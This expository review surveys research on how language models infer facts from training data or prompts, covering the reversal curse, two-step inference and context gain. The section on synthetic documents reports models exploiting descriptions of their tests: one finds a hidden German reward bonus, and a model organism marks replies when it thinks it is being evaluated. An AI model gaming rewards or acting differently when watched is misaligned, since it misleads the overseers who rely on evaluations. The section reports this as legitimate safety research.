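The in-context test also has a shortcut, well known from research on GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it does so about 80 percent of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises the procedure as finding the two names, detecting which one is repeated, and predicting the other.

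This procedure solves every item in the in-context test. In "Douglas acts in the role of wife to Eric. Eric is the husband of", Eric's name is repeated, so the procedure answers Douglas without using the words "wife" and "husband".

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may be solvable by "shallow matching or local entity correspondence", because the prompts contain few people and state the fact outright. They treat the results as evidence of "rule-like generalization beyond memorization", not as a definitive test of whether a model understands relations. They don't raise a similar concern about the questions on implied facts.

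The effect of depth fits the copying explanation. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model needs two kinds of attention head to continue a repeated sequence, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. The copying head uses the other head's output, so the two are normally in different layers. A model needs much the same mechanism to complete a three-part name from the prompt, which would explain why accuracy is about 10 percent with one layer and 85 percent with two.

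The scores of GPT-2 small are harder to interpret. Before training on any families, it completed only 6 to 8 percent of the sentences correctly, even though it can already name the other person in stories about John and Mary. The tasks differ, since the John and Mary answer is a single token, while Zhu and colleagues require a full name and sample the model's output with some randomness. Still, having a copying mechanism doesn't guarantee success. Training on the families may have taught GPT-2 small the relations or how to apply that mechanism to a new kind of sentence.

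After that training, its scores on inverse and symmetric relations differ by at most about three points. The similar scores could mean that the model ignores the relation word or that it has mastered both types of relation.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a relation that takes two steps: if A is the father of B, and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. Completion accuracy for unseen people was near zero at N = 50,000 and 47.6 percent at N = 100,000. They see this as the same sudden improvement with a harder rule, but a model that picked B or C at random would score 50 percent. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a model could get it by naming the only person mentioned once in the prompt. That person is C, since B appears in both facts and the prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about A's grandchild, which names A again.

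### Controls

With small changes to the generator or the questions, researchers could tell whether a model has learned the relation or is using these shortcuts. The last column describes a model that has learned which names belong together but whose answers don't depend on the relation word.

| Control | Example | Result if the model ignores the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tested person two partners | The text states that Gregory is the husband of Noah and the uncle of Raymond. Who is the wife of Gregory? | About 50% correct |
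| Add a person to the prompt | Douglas is the wife of Eric. Douglas is the niece of Alan. Who is the husband of Douglas? | About 50% correct |
| Ask for a relation that doesn't hold | Who is the niece of Gregory? | "Noah", as often as for "wife" |
| Remove the rule from the training families | After "Edward is the husband of Gabriel", the text calls Gabriel Edward's wife, son or niece at random | Accuracy on Gregory's wife stays high |

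The simplest change is to give Gregory two relatives. Both names follow his in the text, so the model has to match "wife" to "husband" and "niece" to "uncle" to do better than 50 percent. The extra person in the prompt makes the same kind of matching necessary in the in-context test.

Asking for a relation that doesn't hold needs more care. Every question in fine-tuning has a person or a job as its answer, so even a model that knows Gregory has no niece might say "Noah" for want of anything better. Researchers could instead compare probabilities, much as Zhang, Li and Wu did with negated sentences:

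R = p(Noah | Who is the wife of Gregory?) / p(Noah | Who is the niece of Gregory?).

A value near 1 would mean that the relation word makes no difference. Another solution is to add questions with the correct answer "nobody" about the training families. These don't break the rule against QA pairs from the evaluation content, since they are about people outside it.

Removing the rule from the training families requires training a second model, but it measures the shortcut directly. The change removes only the fixed pairing of "husband" with "wife", so the names still occur together as before. If the second model also scored above 95 percent on questions like the one about Gregory's wife, the original model's score would not be evidence that it had learned the pairing.

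## Inference from facts stored in the weights

A model can name Gregory's wife by repeating the name that follows his in the text, but this shortcut fails when the model has to act on a fact rather than state it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked models to answer English questions as Pangolin, an invented German-speaking chatbot. No training document showed Pangolin replying in German, so a model had to turn the description into behaviour.

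### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues described seven chatbots, each with its own task. Aardvark, for example, gives the international calling code of a country, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, on 300 identical copies of each description, and then tested it with 100 questions per chatbot. The model performed the right task at most 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

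They then had ChatGPT reword each description 300 times. One version read "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They also added three chatbots whose tasks the training data both described and demonstrated with sample questions and replies. Like Zhu and colleagues' question-answer pairs about the training families, these demonstrations show the model how to use facts from its training data without revealing how the tested chatbots reply.

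Training on reworded descriptions raised accuracy to 17 percent. Even without demonstrations, rewording raised accuracy above that of the untrained model, while demonstrations without rewording had no effect. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that training on biographies worked far better when the data included several versions of each.

An average of 17 percent is hard to interpret, because a model that always replied in German as Pangolin and failed the other six tasks would score 14 percent. When the prompt named only the chatbot's company, the best average was 9 percent, but with one wording of the prompt GPT-3 answered in German most of the time. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when given a new prompt, so poor storage doesn't explain the low scores. The smallest models had more trouble acting on the descriptions, and larger models did better at this.

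Another experiment used 60 chatbots and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 chatbots, the training data also included a description without a source, which matched one of the two. The model was then asked what the other 20 did. It gave TechNews's description for 98 percent of them when TechNews had matched the unsourced description for all 40 chatbots, and for 92 percent when TechNews had matched it for three quarters. The data didn't show which source was right about the tested chatbots, so the model must have relied on how often each source had been right about the other 40. However, the model only had to repeat a description, which is easier than acting on one.

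### From behaviour to a name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task. Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on question-answer pairs describing three chatbots. Pangolin again answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They checked by hand that no pair contained an example of these behaviours. They then showed each model a conversation in which its earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model its name.

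GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time with no examples and at least 84 percent of the time after one or more German replies, so the German replies account for only part of the higher score. It failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

Even the Pangolin result may not involve much inference. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model might first work out a description of the behaviour and then recall which chatbot fits it. But German text could also just activate the idea of German, which training had tied to the name Pangolin. They point out that only the first process would let the model answer questions such as "Which chatbot would not have written these replies?"

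Their other experiment has a better control. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that had read the chatbot descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a model that had not read them needed seven. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped, but it is less clear that the model inferred it was Axolotl, because it called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second round.

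### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of out-of-context reasoning occurs on a much simpler task than any of these. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30, the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be stated either way. Each fact had 30 wordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

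| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

Another experiment in the same study held out examples as this design requires. The training data contained 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions, and for 1,000 of them it also contained the question with its answer. Berglund and colleagues tested Llama models on the other 100 questions. The 1,000 worked examples taught the models to follow an instruction only if it gave the question before the answer, with accuracy above 80 percent in that order and below 7 percent in the reverse order.

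GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79 percent of the time, but when asked for that parent's child, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse as a basic failure of logical deduction, although they noted that models make the same deduction easily when the fact is in the prompt. That leaves two explanations. A model may not have learned that if A is B's husband, B is A's wife, or it may have learned this but be unable to retrieve a fact when prompted with the name that came second in the training text.

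### Word order or missing logic?

Most reversal tests change the order of the names and the relation together, but Zhu and colleagues varied the two separately. Their evaluation texts always put Gregory before Noah, which gives four kinds of question.

| Relation in the question | Same order as the text (answer: Noah) | Opposite order (answer: Gregory) |
|---|---|---|
| Husband, as in the text | Gregory is the husband of who? | Who is the husband of Noah? |
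| Wife, which the text only implies | Who is the wife of Gregory? | Noah is the wife of who? |

The models did badly on the right-hand column, which includes "Who is the husband of Noah?", a question the text answers directly. They did well on "Who is the wife of Gregory?", which the text never answers directly. A model that lacked the logic of inverse relations should instead do badly on the bottom row.

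A second check compared symmetric relations, such as "friend", with asymmetric ones, such as "husband" and "wife". Accuracy was similar for both types in each order. If the reversal curse came from not knowing which word to switch to, questions about friends would have suffered less, because "friend" is its own inverse.

The way these models learn explains why order would matter so much. Training on "Gregory is the husband of Noah" raises

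log p(Noah | Gregory is the husband of),

and no part of the loss rewards the model for producing "Gregory" after "Noah". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point about left-to-right models in general. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model. If the model trains only on the forward relation, then for every reverse question

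score(correct answer) − score(any other answer) = 0.

This matches the finding that the correct celebrity was no more probable than a random one.

If left-to-right training causes the reversal curse, models trained differently should not show it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 percent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0 percent for Llama. Zhu and colleagues used their family data to train a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden words from the text on both sides. Its accuracy on stated relations was nearly the same in both directions, averaging about four points higher in the opposite order.

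Results on multiple-choice questions also suggest that the problem is recall. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on celebrity facts with the name first. Given a description, the model almost never produced the right name, but it picked the name from four options 78.3 percent of the time. When the names are listed as options, the model can start from each one and recall what follows. When the training text put the description first, the model could usually produce the name directly but picked it from the options only 31.4 percent of the time, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

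### What the order-matched tests leave open

Zhu and colleagues also cite facts about jobs, which they wrote in both orders, and report no gap between the two. This comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because both of their question forms, "What is the job of Gregory?" and "Gregory's job is what?", give the person and ask for the job. Neither is a reversal in the sense that applies to Gregory and Noah. A true reversal would give the job and ask for the person, but it would seldom have a single answer because thousands of people share 300 jobs.

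Training on reversed questions can explain the diffusion model's success without any improvement in logic. Whenever training hides "Gregory" in "Gregory is the husband of Noah", the model is trained to produce Gregory's name from Noah's, which is in effect the reverse question. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested how much this matters by training models on facts about invented celebrities with some words hidden. Two of these models answered 86.4 and 45.0 percent of reversed questions correctly. When training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, both scores fell to zero. The same happened on two other datasets.

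Coda-Forno and colleagues then found that the models' hidden states for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and that a linear classifier could not reliably tell such pairs from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the models had stored the two directions separately, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link. So a model that answers reversed questions may have learned the reverse as a second fact rather than inferred it from the first.

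The evidence that word order causes the failures is strong because the models fail even on facts that the text states. The evidence that the models understand the logic of inverse relations is weaker. It rests mainly on questions like the one about Gregory's wife, which a model can answer without using the relation word. Zhu and colleagues conclude that failure to understand inverse relations does not cause the reversal curse. Their results show that reversed order is enough to produce the curse, but not that a model without the order problem would get the logic right. The researchers also did not compare the two orders in a pretrained model.

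Models still do poorly on reversed questions when their training data states other facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues included such facts in their celebrity data. The data from Zhu and colleagues states each relation in the training families both ways, thousands of times, and the models still did poorly on reversed questions about the evaluation families.

### Two-step inference

Reversal starts from one stored fact, but many questions need two. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. If the model may write out its reasoning, it can name Hay first and then recall where Hay was born. Most of this research concerns whether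 the model can answer immediately, which is harder.

With real facts, a model may skip the bridge. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The correct answer is the United States, which also appears near Johansson's name in a great deal of text. Writing h for the first entity, b for the bridge, t for the answer, and r₁ and r₂ for the two relations, a model might use either of these:

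- inference: p(b | h, r₁), then p(t | b, r₂)
- shortcut: p(t | h).

The shortcut gives the right answer without any knowledge of when Johansson was born. Another shortcut is to guess a country that often hosts the Olympics, regardless of the first entity.

Some evidence from real facts suggests that models connect facts through an intermediate entity. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) changed prompts to refer indirectly to a particular person and found that models then internally recalled that person more strongly. It found only moderate evidence that the models went on to use what they knew about the person. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

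Balesni and colleagues avoided the shortcuts by inventing the facts and putting them in separate documents. They generated 693 sets of two people and a city. For 450 sets, they fine-tuned models on questions about each fact and on the two-step question, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained only on questions about each fact. Each question had 30 wordings, which made 68,580 question-answer pairs. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, they trained on pairs about the test facts, so that failure to recall them could not explain wrong answers, and withheld only the pairs that combine those facts.

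The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the individual facts. They did well on the withheld questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored no better than chance when they could not. In the two models where the researchers could measure loss, it was about the same for the correct city as for a city taken at random from another test question.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, got a very different result by changing which combinations they withheld. They trained a small model from scratch on about 40,000 random facts linking 2,000 entities. Five percent of the facts appeared in training only on their own. They derived two-step facts from the other 95 percent and trained the model on some of these too.

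| Test | The two single facts | Other combinations with these facts | The tested combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, familiar facts | Trained | Trained | Withheld | Nearly 100% after long training |
| Wang and colleagues, set-aside facts | Trained | Withheld | Withheld | 0% |
| Balesni and colleagues | Trained | Withheld | Withheld | Chance |

The model appears able to chain facts if researchers withhold only the tested combination from training, but not if they withhold every combination involving those facts. The second test is closer to Zhu and colleagues' rule, because the model has never practised using the evaluation facts in the way the test requires.

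The model fit its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 updates, but until then its accuracy on withheld combinations of familiar facts had never exceeded 9.2 percent. That accuracy approached 100 percent only after about 50 times as much training, a kind of delayed improvement called grokking. On the set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

### Why the second step fails

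Wang and colleagues traced both results to where the model stores its facts. At first, the model appears to memorise each combination as a direct link from the first entity and the two relations to the answer, which is another form of the shortcut. Later it builds a two-step route, in which the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers look up the second fact. This route needs less storage. In one setting the model trained on about 274,000 combinations, so memorising them along with the single facts would take about 314,000 entries, while the two-step route needs at most two copies of each single fact, or about 80,000 entries. But training doesn't push the model to store a fact in its upper layers unless it uses that fact as a second step, and it never uses the set-aside facts that way during training. The model did handle set-aside facts on a different task, comparing the attributes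 of two entities, because it can look up both attributes in the same layers.

Other experiments fit this account only partly. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model can learn to compose facts it has seen only on their own if the training text also presents them in the position the model uses for the second step. But Balesni and colleagues had already tried to put facts in the right layers of Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts, and the model still failed to compose them. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also disputes the link between grokking and the two-step route, reporting that a model can have either without the other.

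The models that Balesni and colleagues tested succeeded in some other settings. They could often combine an invented fact, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, with a real one, such as who created Python. They also succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This second result is weaker evidence of inference, because a document that mentions Russ, Hay and Showing lets the model link Russ to Showing directly. Putting the facts in separate documents prevents this.

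*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for why models fail to combine a new fact with one they already know. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It can say "Japan" when asked for her country, but it often can't answer when asked who her country's head of state is. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, accuracy on 213 such questions was about 30 percent after plain fine-tuning. The same models answered 51 to 54 percent of comparable questions correctly when the facts came from their original training.

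Shi looked at the hidden state where the question refers to the woman's country. Fine-tuning had not moved this state any closer to the one the model has when it reads "Japan." The model had learned to output the word without representing her country as Japan where the second step requires it. When Shi replaced that one hidden state with the model's own state for the new country, accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28 percent to about 54 percent, so the second step worked when given the right input.

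Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the two states together:

L_read = ‖h(her country) − h(Japan)‖² / ‖h(Japan)‖².

Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than with the models' original facts. The training never mentions the head of state, so it doesn't reveal the answer. But it does train the model on phrases such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, which closely resemble the test questions and so help with the first step. The result is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuned models can carry out the second step than that they can find the bridge unaided. The method was designed for bridges that the model already knows, so it may help less with an invented bridge such as Hay.

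### Learning from synthetic documents

Alignment researchers study out-of-context reasoning partly because models may be trained on descriptions of their own tests. A developer can keep a safety test out of the training data but leave in papers that describe it. Berglund and colleagues built their chatbot tasks as a simple version of this situation, and in one experiment they tested whether a model could exploit information from its training data.

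They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, and fine-tuned a second copy on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both copies then learned by reinforcement to write film reviews, with the reward

R = positivity of the review + 10 if the reply is in German.

The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 updates, the copy trained on the Pangolin documents answered in German 88 percent of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. The other copy never found the German bonus and averaged 0.94. Most of the 88 percent comes from the reward, which reinforced German once it appeared. But the two copies differed only in the Pangolin documents, so those documents must have prompted the first German replies.

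Researchers now do this on a much larger scale with synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of articles, reports and posts from a world in which some claim is true, and train another model on them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about an invented family of models called X100, which add the sign § to a reply whenever they believe that someone is evaluating them. Qwen then began to add the sign when it judged that a prompt was an evaluation, so it had applied a rule about X100 models to itself. It also reasoned at length in writing about whether it was being evaluated and whether to add the sign, unlike the models in the two-step tests, which answered immediately.

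Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that used the sign without discussing it, so they then trained it on edited examples of the behaviour. The finished model's use of the sign therefore reflects this supervised training as well as inference. A study could measure inference by describing several such habits, demonstrating some of them and testing the model on the rest, as Berglund and colleagues did when they demonstrated three chatbots and only described seven others.

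### Consequences of a false claim

Another approach is to test whether a model draws conclusions from a claim it has learned. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes training two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on 40,000 to 80,000 documents that assumed one of three falsehoods: that bad baking advice, such as putting frozen butter in cake batter, is correct; that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024; or that the results of sums depend on a person's location.

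For each falsehood, the experimenter had a language model write 20 statements that would be more likely if the falsehood were true, and removed any that merely restated it. For the falsehood about the planet, one statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. There were also 20 negations of such statements. A linear classifier, trained on the model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, scored each statement and negation between 0 and 1. The table shows how the average scores changed.

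| False claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

A rise in the consequences' scores alone would be weak evidence of inference, because training on falsehoods also made the models worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones in general. In the 8B model, the average gap between the scores of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. This effect raises low scores and lowers high ones, so it could raise the score of an unlikely consequence without any inference.

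It can't explain the 8B model's result for mathematics. Scores for the consequences rose from 0.44 to 0.60 while scores for their negations fell from 0.54 to 0.28, so the consequences ended up scoring higher than their negations. The 3B model's results for baking and mathematics show the same kind of split, but its scores for unrelated statements also changed. The 8B model's score for the baking claim rose sharply, while its scores for the claim's consequences barely changed. The planet claim is a poor test because both models already gave it a score of at least 0.85.

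Even the clearest of these shifts may come partly from consequences the model read in its training documents rather than inferred. The experimenter compared the test statements with the claim to remove restatements, but the documents can also state the claim's consequences. For example, a language model that writes 60,000 texts about a newly discovered planet will probably mention new textbooks and revised lessons in some of them.

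## Inference from facts given in the prompt

A researcher who puts the facts in the prompt knows exactly what the model can read there, but the model may still ignore them and answer from memory. The usual check is to ask the same questions again without the facts. The difference is the context gain:

context gain = accuracy with the facts in the prompt − accuracy without them.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives an example of why it matters to score systems both with and without the relevant text. Two systems each score 0.60 with the text, but without it one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The text added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, a difference that can't be seen from the 0.60 alone.

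### Crossing exposure with context

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on questions like "Who is the wife of Gregory?" for half of a set of invented couples. The researcher then asks about all the couples, with and without a sentence in the prompt that names the husband. The percentages below are made up to show how the fine-tuning and the added sentence interact.

| | Facts not in the prompt | Facts in the prompt | Context gain |
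|---|---|---|---|
| Answer trained on | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| Answer not trained on | 5 | 85 | 80 |
| Exposure gap | 90 | 12 | |

The highest score in the table, 97 percent, is the least informative. A model that wasn't given the facts in the prompt would score 95 percent on the same questions, so the facts could add at most five points. The 85 percent in the row below is much better evidence of inference, because the model could answer only 5 percent of those questions without the facts.

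The small gain in the first row doesn't show that the model ignored the prompt either. It may have read the sentence and drawn the right conclusion, but memory would have given the same answer. The gain is also a net figure:

context gain = share of answers that the facts correct − share that they spoil.

If adding the facts to the prompt corrects 10 percent of the answers and makes another 10 percent wrong, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the results changed. Researchers can see this only if they compare the answers to each question with and without the facts.

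When the facts are buried in a long text, the gain also depends on how well the model finds them. Xia therefore adds a condition in which the prompt contains only the relevant passages, and calculates

share recovered = (accuracy with the full text − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with only the relevant passages − accuracy without them).

Two systems may both gain 0.30 from a long text. If one could have gained 0.40 from the relevant passages and the other 0.80, the first recovered 75 percent of its possible gain and the second 37.5 percent.

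### Removing the context

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed the long passages that accompany each question in public question sets. Without the passages, GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41 percent of the questions from HotpotQA, which combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. With the passages it scored 69 percent, a context gain of 28 points. On MuSiQue, a later set whose questions are more closely tied to their passages, it scored 27 percent without them and 51 percent with them.

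If a model answers correctly without the passages, it didn't need them. Fang and colleagues call this knowledge leakage, but it can happen even if the model never saw the test. The model could have learned the facts from Wikipedia, or guessed, since some HotpotQA questions ask which of two named things is older or larger. A model that answers correctly only with the passages has used them in some way, but it may have just copied an answer stated in them.

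The same study also kept the passages and changed the questions. When GPT-4o rewrote the HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40 percent of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that it was not using the question and passages together. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning gave less consistent results. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 83 to 50 percent, which the researchers attribute to memorisation, but Phi-4's rose from 63 to 80 percent. If new wording alone can raise accuracy by 17 points, a fall after rewording is weak evidence of memorisation.

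### Changing the facts

If the prompt contradicts what the model remembers, the two sources lead to different answers, and the answer shows which one the model followed. LastingBench uses this to repair old question sets:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answers each question without the passages, then a reworded version and a contradictory version with them. The program flags the question if the first answer is right, the second is wrong, or the third is the original answer.
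2. For each flagged question, R1 writes out its reasoning, and the program uses this to find the passages that support the answer. It checks that R1 can answer from those passages alone.
3. The program generates several altered versions of the passages that contradict the original fact. It keeps the version with the largest value of PPL(q) − PPL(q | altered passages), where PPL, or perplexity, measures how unexpected the question q is to a model.
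4. It puts the altered passages back into the full text.

The program rewrote 81 percent of the entries in 2WikiMQA, 71 percent in HotpotQA, 61 percent in MuSiQue and 77 percent in a fourth set, MultiFieldQA. These shares probably overstate how much R1 had memorised, because they also include questions that R1 got wrong after rewording. The formula in the third step is also questionable. Fang and colleagues interpret a large value as a strong contradiction of the model's memory, but the formula directly gives higher values to passages that make the question easier to predict.

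The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA. For the "random" column, the program replaced the original answer with an arbitrary one and rewrote the evidence to match.

| Model | No passages | Original passages | Random rewriting | LastingBench rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 69 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 72 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 | 60 | 43 | 33 |
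| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 64 | 47 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 60 | 41 | 41 |

Every model did worse on the rewritten questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 24 points overall. If its accuracy on the unchanged questions stayed the same, it fell about 34 points on the changed ones. The two Qwen models had memorized the least and their accuracy fell the least, as one would expect if memorization had raised the original scores.

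But they still lost 23 and 19 points, and memory may not be the only reason. An altered passage can contradict the rest of a long text or be absurd (one example moves something from Dubai to Mars), and either could cause errors even when a model relies on the passage. The scores don't separate old, memorised answers from other wrong answers. Rewriting can also make questions easier. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MuSiQue rose from 23 to 33 percent.

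Whether a model uses a new fact from the prompt or the answer it remembers depends heavily on how the fact is presented. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier studies whose results seem to disagree. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models gave the remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 study that supplied fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. In another study, which supplied 50 to 100 passages instead of one, models gave the remembered answer less than 3.6 percent of the time. A test that sets the prompt against the model's memory therefore measures how persuasive the text is as well as how much the model relies on memory.

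Looking inside the model doesn't easily show whether it is relying on the prompt or on memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work that identified some attention heads as promoting the prompt and others as promoting memory, and a later finding that the heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly.

When a model gives the new answer, that answer came from the prompt, since memory would have produced the old one. The test also measures inference only if the altered text implies the new answer without stating it. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may have good reason to reject a false passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent on tasks that called for its own knowledge, but 33.7 percent when the prompt contained a plausible contradiction. Many of those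 errors would count as successes in a conflict test.

### Names the model has never seen

Replacing every name avoids the contradiction. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every text with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Handwritten rules kept events in order and made totals add up, so the questions required the same steps as before. An earlier benchmark had asked different questions about real and invented texts, and that difference alone could explain the gap in its results.

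All nine models did worse on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. The largest fall was 15.7 percentage points, for a small Olmo 3 model on questions that needed inference but little arithmetic or work with dates. Familiar names therefore help, but perhaps not with inference in particular, because two Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost similar amounts on reasoning questions (7.0 to 8.1 points) and on questions whose answer the text states outright (6.0 to 9.3 points).

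Tighidet and colleagues also found that models that failed on an invented text rarely gave the answer from the real one. They conclude that direct recall of stored answers is not the main cause of the errors. The evidence for this is limited, because little in a text about an invented space programme would prompt a model to recall Apollo. A text that changed only the fact needed for the answer would be more likely to trigger recall.

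A score well above the guessing rate on unseen entities shows that the model used the prompt, but not that it made the intended inference. Zhu and colleagues' family questions, for example, can be answered just by naming the other person. A low score can also mislead if the model has trouble with the names themselves. With the whole dataset in the prompt, accuracy on reversed questions fell substantially when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the ordinary-sounding names of their fictional celebrities with nonsense words.

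### Events after the model's training

Researchers can also use real material that is newer than the model. It reads naturally and needs no invented names, but a new item often resembles old ones. Kim and colleagues' 40,476 test questions about films, games and music include 13,071 about items released in 2026. On these, GPT-5.5 scored 96.4 percent for film franchises and 17.5 percent for the season in which a game came out, where guessing would give about 25 percent. A new film can belong to an older franchise covered in the model's training data, whereas a game's release season is much harder to work out from older knowledge.

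Correct answers about new material are good evidence that the model hadn't memorised the item, but weaker evidence that it relied on the prompt. The release date may also be a poor guide to when information first appeared, since studios announce films and games long before they release them. Asking the questions without the supporting details would help measure both problems.

### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

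The tests so far compare a model with and without facts in the prompt, whereas Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. The fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed celebrity questions, although guessing among the four names offered would have scored 25 percent. It always chose names it had learned to produce during fine-tuning, whatever the description, so its score reflects a strong bias toward those names as well as an inability to find the right one.

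The comparison was closer on other material. The dataset about "gruds" and "abmes" had 2,200 short articles covering 110 categories of animals and objects. The wrong options were true of something else in the dataset, so familiar wording alone couldn't identify the right answer. The model did better with the articles in the prompt on reworded facts, reversals and syllogisms (if gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, then gruds are rony), even though the researchers included only an eighth of the articles because long prompts caused interference.

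There were exceptions. Putting the articles in the prompt barely helped when they contained only one fact about a category. Fine-tuning alone produced better-than-chance reversals on this dataset, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. For example, a text containing the fact that birds include eagles may also contain the fact that eagles have wings, which makes it easier to conclude that an eagle is a bird. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on syllogisms with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

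Lampinen and colleagues then had a model read the training articles in its prompt and write out what followed from them. Fine-tuning on both the articles and these conclusions often gave better results than giving the model the articles in its prompt. This method is useful for teaching a model new facts, but it changes what the test measures. The training text now states conclusions that the articles only implied, so answering correctly may require only extraction.

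*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) made a similar comparison using 75 short, hypothetical news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, each with five multiple-choice questions. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the item was in the prompt and poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Smaller models struggled even with the item in the prompt, so their failures after fine-tuning are weak evidence about whether they stored the item.

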